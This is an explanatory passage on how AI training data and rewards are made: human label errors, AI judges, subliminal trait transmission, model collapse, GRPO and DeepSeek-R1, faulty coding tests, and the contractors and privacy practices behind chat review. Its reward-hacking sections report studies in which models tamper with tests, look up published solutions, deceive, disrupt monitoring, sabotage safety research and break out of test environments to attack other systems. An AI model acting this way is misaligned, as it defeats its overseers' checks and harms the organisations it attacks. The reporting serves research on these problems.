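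Rubrics are useful mainly where no such exact check exists, but they can also help where one does. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, cites work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise false steps in mathematical solutions that reached the right answer. A check of the answer alone would have accepted those solutions.

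A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, because anyone can read it and see that medication counts for three points. But people do not always write the rubric. For open-ended questions, a system called QuRL gathers the criteria for each question from the web. As with the labels, the developer can then read any single rubric, but probably not all of them.

### Errors in human labels

Most of these comparisons treat the human label as the right answer. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested that assumption on ten well-known collections of examples for testing models. Software flagged the examples where a trained model's prediction strongly disagreed with the label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as an error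 if fewer than three of the five workers confirmed it.

About half of the flagged labels were errors. The average error rate over the ten collections was at least 3.3 per cent, and could be higher because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged. The rate was 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 10 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million doodles. Collections that people had put together more carefully generally had fewer errors than those that relied on automatic collection.

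ImageNet's error rate was 5.8 per cent, or 2,916 of the 50,000 pictures tested. Its makers had reported 99.7 per cent accuracy, but they had asked only whether a picture showed the category on its label. A picture of a dog next to a bicycle passes that test under either label. Many of the "errors" are examples with no single right answer. Only 1,428 of the 2,916 had a clear better label. In 597 cases the workers thought that the old label and the software's suggestion were both right, in 293 they thought that neither was, and in 598 they reached no majority. For the film reviews in the IMDB collection, which are labelled positive or negative, there was no majority in 552 of 725 cases.

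This matters when people use such labels to judge a model. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting ImageNet's wrong labels and worse at predicting the corrected ones, because they had learned the labellers' habits along with the categories. ImageNet has too few errors to change the ranking of the models, but if the share of wrongly labelled pictures were 6 per cent higher, the small model ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

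When a model's label differs from a human's, the model's may therefore be correct. But the study does not show that models label better than people. People reviewed the labels that the software flagged as possible errors and rejected about half of the flags.

### Mistakes that do not average out

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority answer. If five people are each right 78 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 93 per cent of the time. Five copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always do, the majority is right only 78 per cent of the time.

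Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they had PaLM 2 Large write 16 different explanations for each judgement and averaged the verdicts. To get different explanations, they had to add randomness to the model's choice of words, and agreement with people fell from 78 per cent to between 73 and 76 per cent, depending on how much they added. Using 16 explanations was no better than using 4. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five, so the method can help, but neither result comes close to what independent raters would achieve.

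Human mistakes are also correlated. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors in their collections were systematic. People confuse a tiger with a cheetah far more often than with a CD player, and a second person may well make the same mistake. Mistakes in model-written labels are more strongly correlated and occur on a larger scale, since a company that uses one model for a million labels repeats that model's mistakes across all of them.

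Some biases can be measured and cancelled. Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the list, so Lee and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove, because swapping the order does not change the style. This is a particular concern when a model grades its own answers or those of a closely related model. Human raters liked the outcome of the experiment in which PaLM 2 Extra-Small graded its own answers, which is evidence against the worst version of this concern. But the experiment did not measure style bias separately, and the stock phrases from Constitutional AI show that training can exaggerate whatever a judge likes. Human judges have similar biases, such as a preference for long summaries.

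### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can try to filter out bad machine-made data, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case where this may not work. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls as well, although the data never mentioned owls.

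The study, published in Nature in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found the same effect with harmful behaviour. Student models trained on number sequences from a misbehaving teacher model gave harmful answers themselves, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations and a person reading the sequences would have found nothing objectionable.

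In 2025 Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only if teacher and student share the same base model. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in Nature has "mainly" instead of "only". The same publisher's English summary adds that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees. However, developers often use one version of a model to produce data for the next, so a shared base is common.

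Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged. If that is right, training that changes all the parameters should be much less susceptible to the effect. The paper covers models whose parameters are public. In the original study, however, the effect was most reliable in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service. OpenAI does not publish how that service does the fine-tuning, so it remains an open question whether LoRA explains the effect in those models.

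### Model collapse

The last objection concerns models that write the training data itself, generation after generation. A toy example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of real text, and a very simple model learns only how frequent each word is. It writes 1,000 words, and the next model learns from those alone. The chance that the rare word does not appear among them is

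(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 = 0.37

If the rare word does not appear, the second model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can bring it back. Common words last much longer. With more data, say 10,000 words per generation, the chance of losing the rare word in one step falls to about 1 in 22,000. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how much data each generation needs, and finds that collapse comes faster if the models' estimates are also biased.

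If each new model trains on the output of earlier ones for long enough, the model eventually gives all its probability to a single token, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 with experiments that trained models this way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

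But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if developers keep the real text and add each generation's output to it. In the toy example, the rare word would still be in the original 1,000 words, so every later model would be trained on it. The paper also warns that researchers use "collapse" for at least four things, from errors that grow without limit to a loss of variety, so a result about one may not apply to another.

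Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that synthetic data helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on real data plus a growing amount of synthetic data can do worse than one trained on the real data alone. The 2026 review reports a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data stays high enough.

The risk is smaller when a model supplies only the labels. The Segment Anything team repeatedly retrained SAM on masks that SAM had helped to draw, but the photographs were always real, and during those rounds annotators corrected the masks or added missing ones. If SAM overlooked a rare object, the object was still in the photograph, and an annotator could still find it.

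## Scores computed by tests and answer checkers

If the answer to a mathematics problem is 72, software can score an attempt by comparing its final number with 72, and no person or model has to judge it. A score from a fixed check like this is called a verifiable reward. For computer code, the check is usually a set of tests.

### From passes and failures to gradient steps

A pass or a failure is very little information about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. Software gets more out of it by having the model try the same problem several times and comparing the results. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method for this called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, the attempt's advantage is

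Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread, is 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. A gradient step then makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failures less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The advantage applies to every token of an attempt, so a false step in a solution that still ends with the right number also becomes more likely.

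Each attempt with the rarer result has a stronger effect on the model. If seven of the eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of only +0.38, and the single failure has one of −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore want problems that the model solves only some of the time. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes removing some coding tasks that were too easy, along with tasks the model never solved.

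An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need it, because it uses the group's average score instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that made GRPO widely known, adds that predicting the final score is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise what it has written.

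The software also has to correct for attempts that are slightly out of date. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them over 16 gradient steps, during which the model kept changing. The software multiplies each advantage by the ratio p_new / p_old, where p_old is the attempt's probability when the model wrote it and p_new is its probability now. Engineers set a limit, ε, on how far this ratio can move from 1. With ε at 0.2, a passing attempt has no further effect once it has become 20 per cent more likely. DeepSeek found that a low limit discards much of the signal and a high one can make training unstable.

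### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published this work in January 2025 and later expanded it for a journal. The team first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any human examples of how to reason. They took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and told it to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. They rewarded the model for correct answers and, with equal weight, for keeping to this format. The team avoided reward models at this stage because they had seen models exploit them during long training runs.

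Each gradient step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the software scored about 5.3 million attempts. At five minutes per attempt, scoring them by hand would have taken about 220 person-years, and training would have had to wait for the scores 650 times.

The team tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. In the expanded version of the paper, accuracy rose from 15.6 per cent at the start of training to 77.9 per cent at the end. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor. The model's attempts grew much longer during training. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although no one had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning.

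However, the model's pretraining data probably included such examples. The data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that the pretrained model already had substantial potential for reasoning. People had also written many of the exam and competition questions, and the answers that the software used to check the model's attempts. The experiment therefore shows that people do not have to demonstrate the reasoning, as long as they can supply hard problems with known answers to a model already pretrained on a large amount of text.

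R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To turn it into a product, DeepSeek-R1, the team added human work in several places. R1-Zero wrote solutions to several thousand problems, and software kept the ones that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model imitated their style on the rest, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to please users, who like reasoning in the first person, and admits that this style may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

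After training on these examples, the model went through another round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The team then trained the model on about 800,000 further examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems that the model had answered correctly, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The last stage combined fixed checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model.

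The table shows how the scores changed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows exact instructions. AlpacaEval measures how often its answers to general requests are judged better than another model's.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the conversational examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
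| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The conversational examples made the model better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to how few examples there were. The score recovered in later stages of training. On a Chinese mathematics competition, though, the final model scored 78.8 per cent, below R1-Zero's 88.1. The human examples made the model much more useful to ordinary users, but there is little sign that they made it better at mathematics.

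### What a program can check

The method works best where a right answer is easy to recognise. Even in mathematics, the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5, so DeepSeek used an algebra program to compare expressions. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

Computer code has the advantage that software can run it, but the tests may have to be written first. Models can help write them too. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from programming competitions whose official tests are not public, and had a model write programs that generate test inputs. The software then ran old competition submissions through the tests, discarded any test that a correct submission failed, and selected tests that caught the incorrect ones.

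A check can also combine several requirements. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of tasks for testing coding models, includes some in which the model has to make a program faster without breaking it. The reward is

r = c × v

where c is 1 if all the program's outputs are still correct, and v is 1 if the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution. If two functions become two and eight times as fast, the average speed-up (the geometric mean) is four. With a reference of three, v is 1, but a single wrong output makes c zero and the whole reward zero.

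Software can check that an essay has 800 words or that the figures in a balance sheet add up, but no fixed rule can determine whether an argument is convincing or whether an analyst has noticed the risk that matters. Two good analysts may draw different conclusions from the same accounts. Developers therefore have a model score this kind of work against rubrics. DeepSeek regards long reinforcement learning on such tasks as an unsolved problem, because a model in training can find ways to exploit the model that judges it. For this reason, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

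For many tasks, a program can check only part of the result. It can test whether a button on a web page works, but not whether the page looks good. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, describes scoring web pages with a rubric and having an AI agent click through the page in a real browser. Judges that only read the page's code were easier to exploit, since a model could raise its score by writing more code.

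### Tasks and environments made by software

DeepSeek-R1 learned mostly from questions that it could answer in a single response. More recent models also train as agents, taking many actions, such as opening files and running programs, before the software checks the result. This requires an environment, a simulated workplace with files, tools and a checker. Writing thousands of environments by hand would be slow, so developers have automated the work.

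The Qwen Team builds environments from changes programmers have made to real projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each change comes with a description of the problem it solved. Software separates the programmer's fix from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its state before the fix, and sets up a machine that can run the project. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If they don't, an AI agent reworks the checker until they do. The model in training then gets the old code and the description, and must write its own fix.

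Other developers use software to generate more of the task. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent builds the environment, a second writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. It also describes one in which agents deliberately break a working system and the task is to repair it. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 software-generated environments, each a program with its own database, for activities such as shopping, finance and travel. If the task is to change a flight, a checker can look in the database to see whether the booking has changed.

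Skills learned in such invented settings seem to carry over to others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a model given reinforcement learning only on generated tasks improved substantially on three separate tests of tool use. The tasks were also hard enough to be useful, as an earlier DeepSeek model solved only 12 per cent of a sample and the best commercial model 62 per cent.

Some errors in generated environments are easy to find. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes starting all 14,601 environments in one collection before training on them. About 1,000, or 6.9 per cent, were invalid, and most of these failed a check of their own starting state. Under GRPO, a task that no attempt can pass wastes computing but teaches the model nothing false, because all the attempts get the same score. A test that accepts some correct solutions and rejects other correct ones does more harm, and starting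 the environment will not reveal it.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

The best evidence on this problem comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks for comparing models. Like the Qwen Team's tasks, they come from real changes on GitHub. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

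In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the remaining problems. These were the ones that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team confirmed any fault they found. At least 59.4 per cent of the problems, or 82 of the 138, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

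- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of solving the problem. In one case, they required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One original change had fixed three faults, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

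OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably much lower. If the other 362 problems are sound, it is about 16 per cent. That is still high for a set in which three experts had approved every problem, and people review most training tasks much less carefully.

A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not name, and the model recalled the setting from the project's release notes in its chain of thought. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In training, a test like this would reward a model that remembered the setting's name and penalize one that wrote good code but chose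 a different name.

The Qwen Team built an AI judge to remove such tasks from its training data and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the judge scored between 91 and 95 per cent at recognising whether the instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 per cent at recognising whether the tests matched the instructions. The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer who removes unsolved tasks removes many faulty ones along with the hard ones.

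### Reward hacking, mistakes and faulty tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers of the score did not intend. In coding, examples include changing the tests and looking up a published solution instead of working one out. An honest mistake or a faulty test can also separate the score from the quality of the work, so it helps to compare the cases:

| What happens | Score | Effect of training |
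|---|---|---|
| The model makes a mistake, and the tests catch it | Fail | The mistake becomes less likely |
| The model makes a mistake, and the tests miss it | Pass | The mistake becomes more likely |
| The solution is correct, but a faulty test rejects it | Fail | A good solution becomes less likely |
| The model hacks the reward | Pass | The hack becomes more likely |

*The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a pass that an attempt did not deserve. An ordinary false positive happens because the tests are incomplete, while a hack exploits a weakness. A copied solution can be correct, so the final code may not reveal the hack. To identify it, a person or program has to look at how the model arrived at the code.

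A model can hack a test without planning to deceive anyone. It may just have picked up the habit of skipping difficult tests, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They distinguish this habit from reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behaviour earns the score.

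GRPO amplifies hacks most on the hardest problems. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth passes by using a hack, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65, more than either pass got in the earlier example with two passes. On an easy problem, where most attempts pass, a hack gets very little advantage.

The Qwen Team automatically reviewed a model's attempts to see which shortcuts succeeded. Overall, 60 per cent of attempts passed. When the model tampered with the tests, only 47 per cent passed, perhaps because the team had already made tampering harder or because the model tried it mostly when it was stuck. But in the 4 per cent of attempts where the model retrieved an existing solution, 72 per cent passed, so training would tend to reinforce that shortcut.

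Developers can block many of these routes in advance. They can run the tests on a separate copy of the model's work, add the tests only after the model has finished, and cut off internet access for tasks that don't need it. The Qwen Team had already removed later versions of the code, which could contain the fix, from its environments, but its models found other ways. It then added its judge of task quality and a monitor of how the model works. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of problems solved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. If these shares add up to the total, the overall score fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the model had got worse, even though the share solved properly had risen by half.

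Blocking one hack can also lead a model to look for another. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares training with and without a program that blocks known hacks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the agents tried other commands when their actions were blocked.

### What else a model learns from hacking

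In November 2025, Anthropic examined whether models that cheat on programming tests also behave badly elsewhere. It studied reinforcement learning in the kind of training it uses for its own products. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to hack their rewards also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), used more extensive training. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations.

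However, the model appeared to behave well when there was no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no sabotage of research and no attempts at self-preservation, so this model's misbehaviour was narrower than that in the 2025 study. The misbehaviour was also hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. Because the researchers chose environments with known weaknesses, the experiment shows what can happen if a developer fails to prevent hacking, not how often it happens in normal training.

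Højmark and colleagues found a related change in a model they had not deliberately trained to hack. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses the style in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. This gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. To check the method, they also measured an open OpenAI model that another group had trained to hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to hack showed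 a much smaller change.

Telling a model not to hack does not work well. In tests from 2025 that Rogero cites, the evaluation organisation METR found that a model hacked 80 per cent of the time on one task. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and when the model was asked to use only the intended methods, it hacked 95 per cent of the time.

In their 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers also tried to undo the wider damage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A method called inoculation prompting worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so it is still following instructions when it hacks. The model continues to hack, which shows developers where their checks are weak, but it is less likely to learn that it may ignore what people want. Rogero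 notes that researchers do not fully understand why this works and that later work has found gaps in the method. Anthropic's researchers recommend it only in combination with other defences.

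## The work people still do, including reading users' conversations

Software scores most of the attempts in a large reinforcement learning run, but people still write rules and rubrics, produce expert examples, compare answers, review samples and decide when to stop the run. Software can do a version of each job, and the reasons for still using people vary from job to job.

People write the rules because training data cannot determine what a developer wants. OpenAI's instructions to its raters allow ChatGPT to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Chefs often write the second phrase, so a model trained on the web may write it too unless someone decides that a program shouldn't.

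Developers need examples from experts in fields where software cannot check the answer. The Turkish news site Bianet reports that companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier supply developers with programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. These experts write difficult requests and judge the model's reasoning. Much of what they know is in their firms' private files or has never been written down, so developers can't collect it from the web.

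A model can predict which of two answers people will prefer, but only people's choices can show whether the prediction is right. Those choices may change as users get tired of a chatbot's habits.

Reviewing samples can reveal a fault in the score itself, as OpenAI's staff nearly did when they tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Software can return a training run to an earlier checkpoint when the loss jumps, but a run can be worth stopping even when every automatic measure looks normal. When DeepSeek's engineers limited preference rewards to the end of R1's training, they had to weigh the gain in helpfulness against the risk of reward hacking. They could not judge this from the reward alone, because the reward also rises when a model exploits it.

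### A business with 30,000 contractors

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report. That averages about $133 each. Some work for OpenAI pays more than $50 an hour. At that rate, $133 is less than three hours' pay, so many of Mercor's contractors probably work part-time or earn less per hour.

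Bianet puts Mercor's gross revenue in June 2026 at an annual rate of about $2 billion, up from $760 million four months earlier. The June figure is more than twice Scale AI's 2024 revenue. Paying contractors $4 million a day comes to about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly three quarters of the June figure. Most of the money therefore seems to reach the contractors, though their share is smaller if revenue has kept growing.

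Mercor, which recruits people whose judgement is used to train AI models, claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of those who apply. Applicants first have to pass a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses their answers and the way they speak.

The work is often insecure. In April 2026 Scale AI, which owns Outlier, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over workers' employment status, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and the harm of viewing disturbing material. Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation, faces claims of wage theft and of wrongly treating workers as contractors.

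These conditions can affect the labels as well as the workers. A communications specialist who worked on a leading laboratory's model told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that contractors were not paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. A rater in that position has a strong reason to hurry. The rubrics also kept changing, so two people who rated similar answers a week apart may have applied different rules.

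### Does anyone read my messages?

People read some users' conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate the replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, which can include whole conversations.

For each conversation, the reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rates them from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. OpenAI wants the ratings to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and more restrained, with fewer emojis. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise check whether a reply is true. The firm Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the reviewers, and Mercor handles the payments. One reviewer, who earned more than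 $50 an hour, called the work repetitive and said the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted each other.

Reviewers see a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and sometimes where they may live, but they do not see usernames. In some conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential.

The chance that a reviewer reads any one person's messages is probably small. Suppose 500 reviewers each work 30 hours a week and spend ten minutes on a conversation. They would read 90,000 conversations a week, while ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If every conversation came from a different person, the reviewers would reach about one user in 10,000 each week and one in 190 over a year. The hours and minutes are guesses, and OpenAI may also use real conversations in other projects.

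Other companies do this too. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models, and Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that "humans may review some saved chats". In 2025, contractors for Meta told Business Insider that people gave its chatbots their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The contractors, whom Meta had hired through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr, said they saw unredacted personal data more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies.

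### What the privacy filter misses

OpenAI says it removes personal details from conversations before reviewers see them. It does this with Privacy Filter, a small model that masks eight kinds of text, including names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. OpenAI has released a version for anyone to use. It reports that on a standard test the filter found 98 per cent of the personal details, and that about 94 per cent of what it masked was personal.

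A miss rate of 2 per cent adds up over a long conversation. If someone mentions ten personal details and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

or nearly one in five. This is only a rough guide. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own work, which may do better, but real chats may also be harder than the test.

OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. OpenAI also describes the released model as "not an anonymization tool". Even if the filter caught all eight kinds of text on its list, people could still recognise someone from other facts. A message about a rare illness, a divorce and a job at the only school in a village might contain none of the eight, yet a neighbour would know who wrote it. The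 memories summary can make the writer easier to recognise by adding their earlier topics and location.

Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a help page that mentions human review to improve models. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, though probably where few users would look. OpenAI then changed its page on opting out, but the new text did not mention human readers.

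A help page may not be enough to inform users in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them. On that reading, OpenAI must tell users about its contractors even if the contractors cannot see usernames. But the case did not involve OpenAI, and a court could still decide that the help page was sufficient.

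### What the settings change

OpenAI may train on a ChatGPT conversation, and let reviewers read it for that purpose, unless the user has turned off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts.

Anthropic has a similar setting for its chatbot, Claude. It introduced the choice in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and required existing users to make it by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. New users see the choice when they sign up, but training is already switched on, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Someone who clicks through without reading therefore agrees to training, so IBTimes Australia is only partly right to describe the setting as opt-in.

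Further differences appear in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and in two Anthropic help pages, *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and *Is my data used for model training?*:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What turning the setting off does | Keeps new conversations out of training | Keeps new and stored conversations out of future training runs |
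| Private mode | OpenAI does not train on temporary chats | Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude |
| Clicking thumbs up or down | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Other exceptions | Sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work | Conversations that safety software has flagged |

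Users can easily miss that giving one reply a thumbs-down may hand over the whole conversation, even if they have opted out. Anthropic's setting reaches further back than OpenAI's, but it does not affect models that have already learned from a conversation or training that has already begun. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

People may still read a user's conversations after the user opts out of training. OpenAI allows authorised staff and service providers to open conversations to investigate abuse, help users who contact support and handle legal matters. Business accounts have different terms, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business data under the consumer settings described here.

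Anthropic removes the link to the user's account before any review and limits access to "a small number of personnel involved in model training", according to *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. The company does not say how many people that is. Both companies advise people to be careful about entering sensitive information.

### When the human rating comes from a chatbot

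Some contractors paid for their judgement have been passing the work to AI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarises a second 404 Media investigation, based on internal documents and interviews with three people who had worked on OpenAI projects. Two of them said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". According to one document, some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Nobody outside those projects knows what share of the ratings came from a chatbot, and the people running them may not either.

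Reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. They also may not use AI detectors, which the guidelines call unreliable, so they look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of the em dash and unusually fast work. These are weak signs of AI use, because some honest contractors write quickly or use many dashes, and anyone using AI can delay submitting. Mercor says that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

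When a contractor pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, the resulting label is AI feedback, even though the developer paid a person to make it and recorded it as human.

Comparing raters with each other may not expose this. A model can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, so copied ratings could look normal. Two contractors who used the same chatbot might even agree with each other more often than honest raters do, and a developer could mistake that for quality. Raters who choose at random are easier to catch. They would agree with other raters only half the time, compared with about 73 per cent for the InstructGPT contractors, and a hundred repeated comparisons would usually reveal the difference.

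A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told 404 Media that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Random choices make people's preferences look weaker than they are without favouring any particular kind of answer, whereas choices copied from a chatbot push the reward model towards the kinds of answer the chatbot rates highly. Copying would be a particular problem in Project Lily, because a contractor who asked ChatGPT to rate its replies would be relying on a model with the habits that OpenAI wants to remove. The accounts of the dismissals do not show that this happened there.

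A company can only be sure that a person made a judgement by watching them make it. Platforms already do some of this, and it has harmed workers. Screen monitoring was one of the complaints in the case Scale AI settled, and a security breach involving Mercor exposed screenshots of contractors' computers, recorded job interviews and facial data.

### Which jobs are likely to stay human

Automation has not yet reduced the demand for this work. OpenAI says it increasingly uses synthetic data, such as prompts written by its models, but it still trains on material from human trainers. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists data from crowd workers among the company's sources. Mercor's revenue more than doubled in four months over the same period. Demand has probably held up because developers automate the easy judgements and then pay people for harder ones. Mercor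 recruits lawyers and bankers, for example, whereas ImageNet's workers clicked on pictures of cats.

That growth is poor evidence that any particular job will last, since the contractors are producing the data that teaches models to do the same work. The dismissed contractors had in effect automated their own jobs. Rating chat replies seems especially easy to automate. Software can count emojis without any training, and AI feedback has matched human feedback in training models to write summaries and helpful replies. However, a chatbot's rating can pass for a person's without being as good, especially if the checks are weak.

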